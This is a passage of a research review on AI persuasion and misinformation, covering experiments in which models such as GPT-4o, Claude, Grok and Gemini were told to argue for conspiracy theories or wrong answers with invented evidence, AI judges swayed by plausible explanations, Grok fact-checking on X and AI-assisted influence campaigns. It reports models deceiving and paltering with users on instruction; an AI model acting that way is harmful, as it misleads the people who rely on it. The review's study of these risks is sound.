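All of this fits the first prediction but doesn't test it, because the chatbot's claims were almost all true. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims in the 2024 study as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Good evidence can evidently change people's minds, but testing whether bad evidence does so just as well required asking the model to argue for the conspiracy theories.

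### The same theories, argued both ways

In a paper revised in July 2026, Costello and colleagues report four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the model argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the true position.

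The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third study used the standard version with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| GPT-4o version and instruction | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Supporting claims that were false, when arguing for the theory |
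|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, true claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two studies the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The standard safeguards made almost no difference, because the model followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

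In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But part of the gap may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 70 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and the opposite holds for someone who starts at 30. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. As a share of the room available, the average rise was larger than the average fall, at about 30% of the way to certainty compared with 22% of the way to complete disbelief.

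### Better marks for the misleading AI

Participants also rated the AI, and in the first two studies they preferred the one that promoted the theory. In the first study, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that told them the truth. They also gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them something new, compared with 5.14. They found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one.

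These preferences are understandable, because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against a theory also challenged their judgement. They may also have heard the official account before, while the case for the theory contained more surprises. But the ratings show that asking people which AI argues better, or which one they trust, would favour the wrong one. A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings would reward it for promoting conspiracy theories.

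### How well corrections worked

Everyone who had talked to the misleading AI then learned that it had probably given them false information. A new copy of GPT-4o read the earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study, to about six points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to about three points below.

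One participant in the second study was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the theory at 49%. Her rating rose to 99% after the model supported the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than undid the damage, which is true relative to people's original beliefs. But people started out believing far too strongly in theories that were nearly all false. Those who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12 or 13 points below where they started. By that standard, people whom the AI misled and then corrected still believed too strongly, by about 6 points in the first study and 10 in the second. The comparison isn't perfect, because the corrections dealt with particular false claims and the other conversations challenged the theory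 as a whole.

The corrections also took place under ideal conditions. They came within minutes, reached everyone, and used a full record of what the model had said. Outside an experiment, someone who hears a false argument may never see a correction, or may see one that answers a different version of the argument.

### Using only true claims

In the third study, telling the model to be truthful cut the rise in belief in the theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. So true claims had an advantage under that instruction. The researchers had not registered this study in advance, and they recruited its participants separately, but the drop is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

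The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. It often began by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. In the rest, the model promoted the theory, but its effect was roughly 7.7 points, 64% of what it had been without the instruction.

Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides. Based on their figures, however, those conversations seem to explain a little under half of it, and weaker arguments the rest. The weaker arguments matter more for anyone hoping to rely on such an instruction, because a model that always obeyed would still have raised belief in mostly false theories by more than seven points while trying to say only true things.

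False claims weren't essential to raising belief in the first two studies either. Belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. This comparison isn't an experiment, and some theories may have had more suggestive facts in their favor, but it fits the results of the third study.

### True sentences and false conclusions

The Moon landing was among the subjects participants chose. A model that is not allowed to lie can still tell a reader who doubts the landing several accurate things: the astronauts' photographs show a black sky without stars, the flag looks as if it is rippling even though there is no air, NASA no longer has the original tapes of the first moonwalk, and the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

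Stars are missing from the Moon landing photographs because the sunlit ground was bright, and an exposure short enough for the ground is too short for the stars. Photographs from a real landing would therefore show a starless sky. The flag appears to wave because it had a rod along its top edge and the fabric was creased.

Suppose a reader who doesn't know this gives the hoax a 10% chance. She guesses that a photograph taken on the Moon would lack stars one time in four and a studio photograph three times in four, so for her the starless sky has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the hoax. If she makes the same mistake about the flag, the two facts together have a ratio of 9, and her confidence in the hoax rises from 10% to 50%. With the correct ratios, which are close to 1, her confidence would hardly have changed.

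She misjudges how likely the facts would be if the landing was real, and the argument contains nothing about that likelihood. It also omits the 382 kilograms of rock that the astronauts brought back, but a reader could draw the wrong conclusion from the photographs even if nothing had been hidden from her.

Costello and colleagues call the accuracy of individual claims *local truth* and the accuracy of the conclusion *global truth*, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related. Paltering uses accurate claims to lead people to a false conclusion. An instruction to use only true claims improves local truth directly, but it improves global truth only if the model stops arguing for a conclusion when the facts contradict it, as GPT-4o did in about one conversation in seven.

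### Differences between newer models

The fourth study tested four of the most advanced models at the time, with their ordinary safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the theories.

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
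| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

The first three models also lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when they argued against the theories. Claude raised belief more than it lowered it and Gemini did the reverse, so true claims had no consistent advantage across the three models.

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that rarely promotes conspiracy theories on request, and that at least three leading developers had not done so. GPT-5.2 seldom argued for the theories, so its results are not evidence that people recognized such arguments as false.

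Among the other three, the model with the fewest false claims was the most persuasive, and the one with the most false claims was the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the weak link between inaccurate claims and persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found. False claims seem to add little to a model's persuasiveness when it has plenty of suggestive facts, so accuracy is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

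### Believing a theory and posting about it

In the same study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. None of the posts went online, because the researchers did not want to cause anyone to spread false claims.

Here the truth had a clear advantage. Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was clearly different from zero. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against the theory had roughly three times as much effect on posting as arguing for it.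 The full-sample ratio of 28 is misleading because it includes the conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued for the wrong side.

Perhaps people post only when they are fairly sure. Someone whose belief rises from 55 to 75 may find the theory plausible without wanting to say so in public, while a fall to 35 is enough to stop her from posting. This can't fully explain the difference, which was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's position. Costello and colleagues cite research finding that most people don't want to share false content and that sharing it damages their reputation somewhat. A conversation that raises doubts about a theory may remind people of that risk even if they still believe it.

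Earlier research suggests that people's stated intentions to share are a reasonable guide to what they actually share. The result is good news about ordinary users who are half convinced after talking to a chatbot, but it has little bearing on people who already want to spread a theory and use a model to write the posts.

### Advisers who are always wrong

Conspiracy theories make an awkward test, because the true side and the false side differ in more than truth. One is usually familiar and the other surprising. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, and the tempting wrong answer is day 5.)

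Participants first answered all the questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was a language model that was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct. On the first four questions it was always right, always wrong or, in some of the experiments, right half the time. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

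| Experiment | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Switched after four right answers from the adviser | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two experiments used questions on which people were very unsure, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of them would have switched by chance. The third used the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so only about 3% would have switched by chance, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of people out of a correct answer. The adviser with a perfect record persuaded 38%, but the difference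 could be due to chance.

With feedback, people learned to ignore the bad adviser, but they also readily followed the good one when it was wrong. This was a sensible inference, because by the fifth question the participant had seen that two of her first four answers were wrong, though she had been confident in both, and that the adviser had made no mistakes. The 48% had no such reason to trust the adviser, because nothing had shown them that it was reliable.

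People followed the AI readily from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed its mistakes. In the second experiment, participants who had talked to the unreliable adviser said afterwards that it had been wrong somewhat more often than the reliable one, but this suspicion had not stopped them from following it. People also could not tell why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they thought honest error was about as likely as an instruction to mislead.

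### Bare hints, conversations and human advisers

Part of the third experiment replaced the conversation with a single line that named one answer as correct. Without feedback, only 16–19% of people switched to the wrong answer after reading this line, compared with 38–48% after a conversation. Explanations added to single answers had a much smaller effect in the headline experiment, but people there could not ask questions or have their doubts answered. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people similarly trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong.

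Conversation may also have helped people to recognise the truth. On the first four questions of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, 81% switched when it argued for the true answer and 48% when it argued for the false one. With hints, 25% switched to the true answer and 32% to the false one. A conversation may expose a bad argument, while a bare hint gives people nothing to examine. The evidence is imperfect because an adviser that was right on one of these questions was right on all four, and the difference was small in the first conversation. Still, the pattern is consistent with epistemic vigilance, and it appeared when people had a confident view of their own.

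In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant. Both kinds of adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, and all the participants got feedback. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, 90% switched to the AI's answer when it had a perfect record, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. A perfect record made much less difference for human advisers (51% and 45%). Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often knew too little to explain even a correct answer convincingly.

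Human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the true answer and 33% when arguing for the false one. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. If an adviser is equally likely to argue for either answer, learning that a human persuaded someone raises the probability that the answer is true from 50% to 66%, while learning that GPT-5 did so raises it only to 55%. The experiment was too small to show that this difference between humans and AI is real, but there is a plausible reason for it. Humans did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had initially rejected, persuading only 26%. GPT-5 defended whichever answer it was given, using four times as much text as the humans and far more mathematics.

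### When the truth had an advantage

To find out when true claims have an advantage, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments. In each conversation, the AI disagreed with the participant and its record could not reveal the answer. Participants switched 81% of the time when the AI was right and 71% when it was wrong. Almost all of this gap came from participants who had been confident.

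| Participant's confidence | Switched to a true answer | Switched to a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Confidence made people who were right considerably harder to persuade, and people who were wrong only slightly harder. This makes sense if people who are confident and right often know something relevant, such as how doubling works, that they can use against a bad argument, while people who are confident and wrong have less to use against a good one. This analysis was exploratory, and the figures in the table are estimates from a statistical model. By these estimates, the AI still succeeded in 60% of its attempts to talk confident people out of correct answers.

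True claims also had an advantage because the AI abandoned them less often. It gave up its assigned position in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, but in only 1 of 1,467 in which it defended the truth. Nearly half of these retreats were on the sourdough question, because working out the sizes day by day shows that the false answer can't be right. GPT-5 never gave up its position, but the researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most trouble. If newer models are better at holding a false position, this part of the truth advantage will shrink.

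When the models had to defend a false answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. Merely misleading statements almost never appeared without false ones, which is unsurprising since the models were allowed to lie. Misleading statements were still associated with more success, but the two people who coded the conversations agreed less about them than about any other category. Flattery early in a conversation was also associated with success, although the study can't show that flattery was the cause.

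### How far the results reach

The results from the conspiracy studies and the reasoning questions are more consistent than their main findings suggest. Costello and colleagues included only people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among similar people. Jones and colleagues did find an advantage among confident people, but no conspiracy study has made the matching comparison. Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that AI can talk believers out of a conspiracy theory, but nobody has tested whether it can talk firm sceptics into one.

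Both sets of studies also used subjects on which people's own judgement was little help. Students initially got 49% of the reasoning questions right, about chance level, and each participant in the conspiracy studies was already unsure about the theory discussed. A model would surely find it harder to persuade people of something they know is false, such as that Paris is in Germany, so the truth probably does better across everything people read than it did here. But the experiments give a fair picture for claims on which readers have no settled view, which are the ones they are most likely to ask about.

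The samples are narrow. The first three of Jones and colleagues' experiments used psychology students, mostly women, with an average age of 21. The conspiracy studies recruited American adults through a survey marketplace, and participants in the first two averaged 59 years old. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction and that frequent users were harder to persuade, while politics, religion and age made no clear difference. Frequent users may have learned some caution from experience, or people who were already cautious may have kept using AI for other reasons.

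It is also unclear how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The 2024 corrections held for two months, but for ethical reasons every participant in the later studies received a correction before leaving, so there is no comparable figure for a theory that someone came to believe after talking with a model. If true beliefs last longer because everyday life keeps confirming them, true claims could have an advantage that doesn't show up in a single session.

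People may not often see true claims confirmed in everyday life, though. Jones and colleagues' participants learned to distrust a bad adviser because the right answer appeared on the screen moments after each conversation. Someone who accepts a model's account of whether a minimum-wage rise reduced employment may wait years for a clear answer, and by then she will have trouble remembering where she got her opinion.

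## How model-written reasons enter public debate

In the experiments, researchers showed each argument to one reader, but in public debate an argument may not reach anyone. Plenty of evidence shows that people use models to write and check arguments, but there is much less about how many others see the results. Outside of experiments, there is very little evidence about whether those others change their minds.

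### Asking Grok in public

On X, anyone can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers in the same thread, where anyone reading the replies can see its reasons.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10% sample of the requests from January and February 2026 that contained one of four English phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day in total. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, estimates that tens of thousands of people ask Grok for a fact-check each day. Both figures could be right, since people also use other phrases and other languages.

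People use Grok for more than fact-checking. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, just after X introduced the feature. Users wanted information in 37% of them, verification in 18%, and help with a debate, such as being told who was right, in 12.5%.

The median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, and Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok mainly informs the person who asked. But the median doesn't show how large the biggest audiences were, and a reply under a viral post may have thousands of readers. Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once. That figure probably understates repeat use, because they worked from a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who had asked five times could easily appear in it only once.

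### How often Grok is right

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. In a later version with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%, so Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did.

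Although agreement was only 58%, many of the disagreements were mild. Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot that answers questions on X, gave the same rating to about 53% of the posts they both rated. One rated a post true and the other rated it false in only about 14% of cases.

Breaking news is harder to fact-check because reliable reports are scarce in the first hours, when many people want an answer. Mantzarlis thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong overall, but notes that it confidently spread false claims about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and US strikes on Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes similar problems in June 2025.

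People often doubt posts that are accurate. Among the doubted posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample. Among the verdicts it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity were always right, someone who saw Grok confirm a doubted post should be about 84% confident in it. But two models that search the same web pages can make the same mistakes, so the real figure could be lower. Confirming true claims is still useful, and professional fact-checkers rarely do it. Only 8% of the verdicts in a large collection of their work were "true".

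Grok's reasons seldom help anyone check its verdicts. Wack and Warren found that 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. Better tools may not be enough to make the verdicts reliable either. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. It found that models needed carefully selected material to give reliable results, even when they could reason at length and search the web.

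### Whether the answers change beliefs

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in earlier studies. When participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this did not happen with Perplexity.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Correct verdicts evidently don't help much if readers ignore them, or if the model's occasional errors and unsure answers mislead readers about other headlines.

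Both experiments showed fact-checks to people who hadn't asked for them. Someone who tags Grok has asked for an answer and may trust it more for that reason, or may only want support for their side of an argument. Wack and Warren used a model to classify the requests by their wording, and it labeled 24% as rhetorical or as not asking anything. Neither they nor Bobek and colleagues could observe whether anybody on X changed their mind.

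### Posts and opinion articles drafted by models

Readers can see when Grok wrote a reply, but they usually can't tell when a person has posted a model's argument as their own. Researchers therefore use statistical detectors to estimate how common this is.

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 models had written or revised about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, up to 24% in corporate press releases, and about 14% in United Nations press releases. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell and colleagues reported that their detector flagged about 9% of new articles from the summer of 2025 as at least partly AI-generated. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were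 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain such text. The researchers read 100 flagged articles from across their sample, and only five disclosed the use of AI.

Detectors make mistakes, and these figures are at least a year old. Detectors also can't distinguish a columnist who had a model tidy her sentences from one who asked it for three reasons to support a conclusion, and only the second columnist published a model's rationale. The figures therefore show that much public argument has been written or edited with a model, but not how much of the reasoning came from one.

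Researchers at the University of Zurich measured changes of mind in a field test, without the participants' consent. From late 2024, they secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users publicly mark the replies that changed their view. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI's success rate was three to six times that of human commenters. They dropped their plan to publish after the moderators objected, so the result was never peer reviewed. It also may not apply elsewhere, because users of that forum ask strangers to change their minds, which few people do in other settings.

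### Invented references in official reports

References let readers check a claim, but few readers look them up, so an invented one can go unnoticed for months. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book his colleague had never written. The report also cited other works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

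The recommendations stayed the same after the corrections, perhaps because the remaining evidence was strong enough to support them. But the lack of change also means that the invented works had not led anyone to the recommendations. Like a post-hoc explanation, they had only made the text look better supported.

In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that the US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health cited several studies that do not exist.

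In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced that the company had banned accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the institute falsely attributed work to real researchers. This is harder to catch than an invented book, because a reader who looks up the name will find a real expert.

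### A front research center and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two larger campaigns. In one, Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank on relations between India and Latin America. Its leader, Mia Clark, was invented, but its local staff were real people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they apparently did their research in good faith without knowing who employed them. Much of what the center published was their own work. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, but also to create fake leaked documents.

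The Iranian campaign relied more on written argument. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, mainly about the US-Iran war. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one outlet, Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles under four of these names. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write publishable articles a few years ago.

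*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) lists several official reactions. The table also includes the school events that NPR describes and, for comparison, a China-linked campaign that OpenAI reported in June 2026.

| What the operators did | What visibly followed |
|---|---|
| Russia: spread a fake recording in which a Bolivian water company employee warned that the government would cut off water to La Paz | The Bolivian government issued a denial |
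| Russia: spread the claim that Ecuador was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine | A fact-checker published a correction |
| Russia: posed as a Peruvian education authority and asked schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a divisive Ukrainian nationalist | At least one school did. After a Polish news report, a member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters |
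| Iran: placed almost 100 articles by invented journalists | About a dozen small and medium outlets ran them, and readers hardly reacted |
| China: posted comments and images blaming AI data centers for higher electricity prices | Almost nothing |

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, while PC Gamer reports that the data center campaign got a 1. The ratings reflect how far a story spread and who responded to it. A government may deny a rumour because many people believe it or because officials fear that they soon will. No one surveyed Bolivians to find out how many believed the rumour there.

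The strongest reactions followed fake evidence and impersonation. A recording of a water company employee sounds like direct evidence, so it needs no supporting argument. Of the material in these campaigns, the Iranian articles were the most like a model's rationale. Publishers ran them, but they drew little response. This comparison is rough because the campaigns also differed in subject, country and skill.

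Some of the evidence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. The Russian operators claimed credit to their superiors for successes that OpenAI found they had not caused. OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service, so it has no record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

### When the reader is another model

Some false text may be written mainly for AI models to read. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites covering 14 American states. Researchers think its purpose is to get chatbots to favor certain candidates. If this works, a voter who would never have visited one of these sites gets its claims from an assistant she trusts, perhaps with a link as evidence.

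Tests give mixed evidence on how well chatbots resist false stories. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false stories and found that one supported its answer with links to the kind of fake news article that the charity often debunks. After Full Fact published a correction about AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used it to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly. In contrast, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

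Models can also come to accept a falsehood that is repeated in conversation. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes tests of seven models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to agree with repeated false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely, and all seven did worse on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Four of the models corrected every error when given a second chance. All seven are now old, so their ranking matters less than the weakness on obscure topics, where a model was trained on fewer accurate texts that contradict the falsehood.

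Developers also use models as judges to score other models' answers and help train those models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such judges on questions about images, including medical scans and charts. Each judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

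| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and their ability to tell them apart (d′) hardly changed. Their threshold for accepting an answer (c) fell by about 0.4, compared with about 0.26 for people who read one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would barely notice that the judges were accepting more wrong answers.

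An explanation had to support the particular answer to make the judges more lenient. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, so they weren't just responding to the presence of some text. Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasive techniques, from threats to dense lists of facts, but these added nothing to the effect. The effect was largest in the eight open models, at about 20 percentage points, while two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation. Most of the judges also struggled to answer the questions themselves, and a judge that can answer them has less need to rely on an explanation.

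If a platform used a weak judge to screen comments, a false comment with reasons attached would be more likely to get through than one without them. Training a model on the judge's scores would also reward it for attaching such reasons, as would training it on ratings from people who can't check the answer.

### How far scarce attention limits the harm

Simon accepts that models persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will matter as much elsewhere as some people claim. Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The experiments avoid the problem of getting attention by paying people to talk to a chatbot.

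Campaign costs support this argument. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A model writes arguments for almost nothing, so the cost should have fallen much further if writing had been the main expense. Most of the remaining money presumably goes on getting voters to read or listen.

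In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the effect of one political conversation mostly faded within months. Costello and colleagues found that people who became more confident in a conspiracy theory were hardly more willing to post in its favor. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

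Public debate was also full of misleading claims before chatbots, and existing safeguards catch few of them. X's main safeguard is Community Notes, which displays user-written corrections that other users rate as helpful. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the US midterm elections that the monitoring company NewsGuard examined. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about in Wack and Warren's sample ever displayed a note, typically about seven hours after the first question to Grok, while Grok usually answered within a minute. Grok's answers were imperfect, but without them most people who doubted a post would have received no answer from X.

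Scarce attention is a good reason to expect less from campaigns than the laboratory results suggest, but a weaker reason to doubt that assistants have influence, because users come to them. Someone who tags Grok or asks a chatbot about the minimum wage has already given it her attention, often on a subject where she has no firm view. If she keeps returning to the same source, it also matters less that the persuasive effect of each answer fades.

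Most of these people ask honest questions, and the assistant usually has no instructions to mislead them. The conversations in which a model moved people 13 points towards an assigned position are therefore a poor guide to how assistants affect them. Their beliefs depend more on how accurate the assistant is by default, whether it sides with them, and whether someone has planted false sources for it to find. On current evidence, asking an ordinary question about a widely discussed claim probably leaves the user better informed. This is much less certain for breaking news, obscure local races, and questions that already contain the user's opinion.

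Field evidence could settle much of this. For example, X could hide Grok's replies from a random half of the people who open a thread, then ask both groups a day later whether they believe the original post. This experiment would measure exposure and belief in the same people, which none of the studies of Grok's use on X has done.

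## How assistants can express uncertainty

Asad and colleagues found that a model can write a firm defence of an answer it rates as probably false. Readers see only the defence, so the rating can help them only if the model's wording conveys it and they use it in their own judgement. Much of the information is lost between the model's rating and the reader's judgement.

Researchers can often measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Before a model writes each piece of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. When a question has four lettered options, the probability of the letter the model picks can serve as its confidence in that option. When a question has no listed options, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

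### Scoring confidence

To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

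Brier score = sum over answers of (confidence − outcome)² / number of answers

Lower values are better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions, with 90% confidence in five answers, of which four are right, and 40% confidence in the other five, of which two are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0.05. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.205.

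Two people read the answers without seeing these confidence levels. One finds every explanation convincing and gives each answer a 90% chance of being right. The other knows only that the assistant gets about six in ten answers right, and gives each a 60% chance.

| Whose confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.71 |
| Reader who gives every answer 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
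| Reader who gives every answer 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the *area under the curve* (AUC), a measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

The reader who says 60% every time has a perfect ECE, although she can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Her Brier score is worse than the assistant's because that score depends on discrimination as well as calibration.

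### How well models know their own errors

An assistant can express doubt about an answer only if it can tell that the answer may be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that the AUC of models' confidence, which measures how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones, is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. That is far better than guessing, but to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

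### What readers learn from an ordinary explanation

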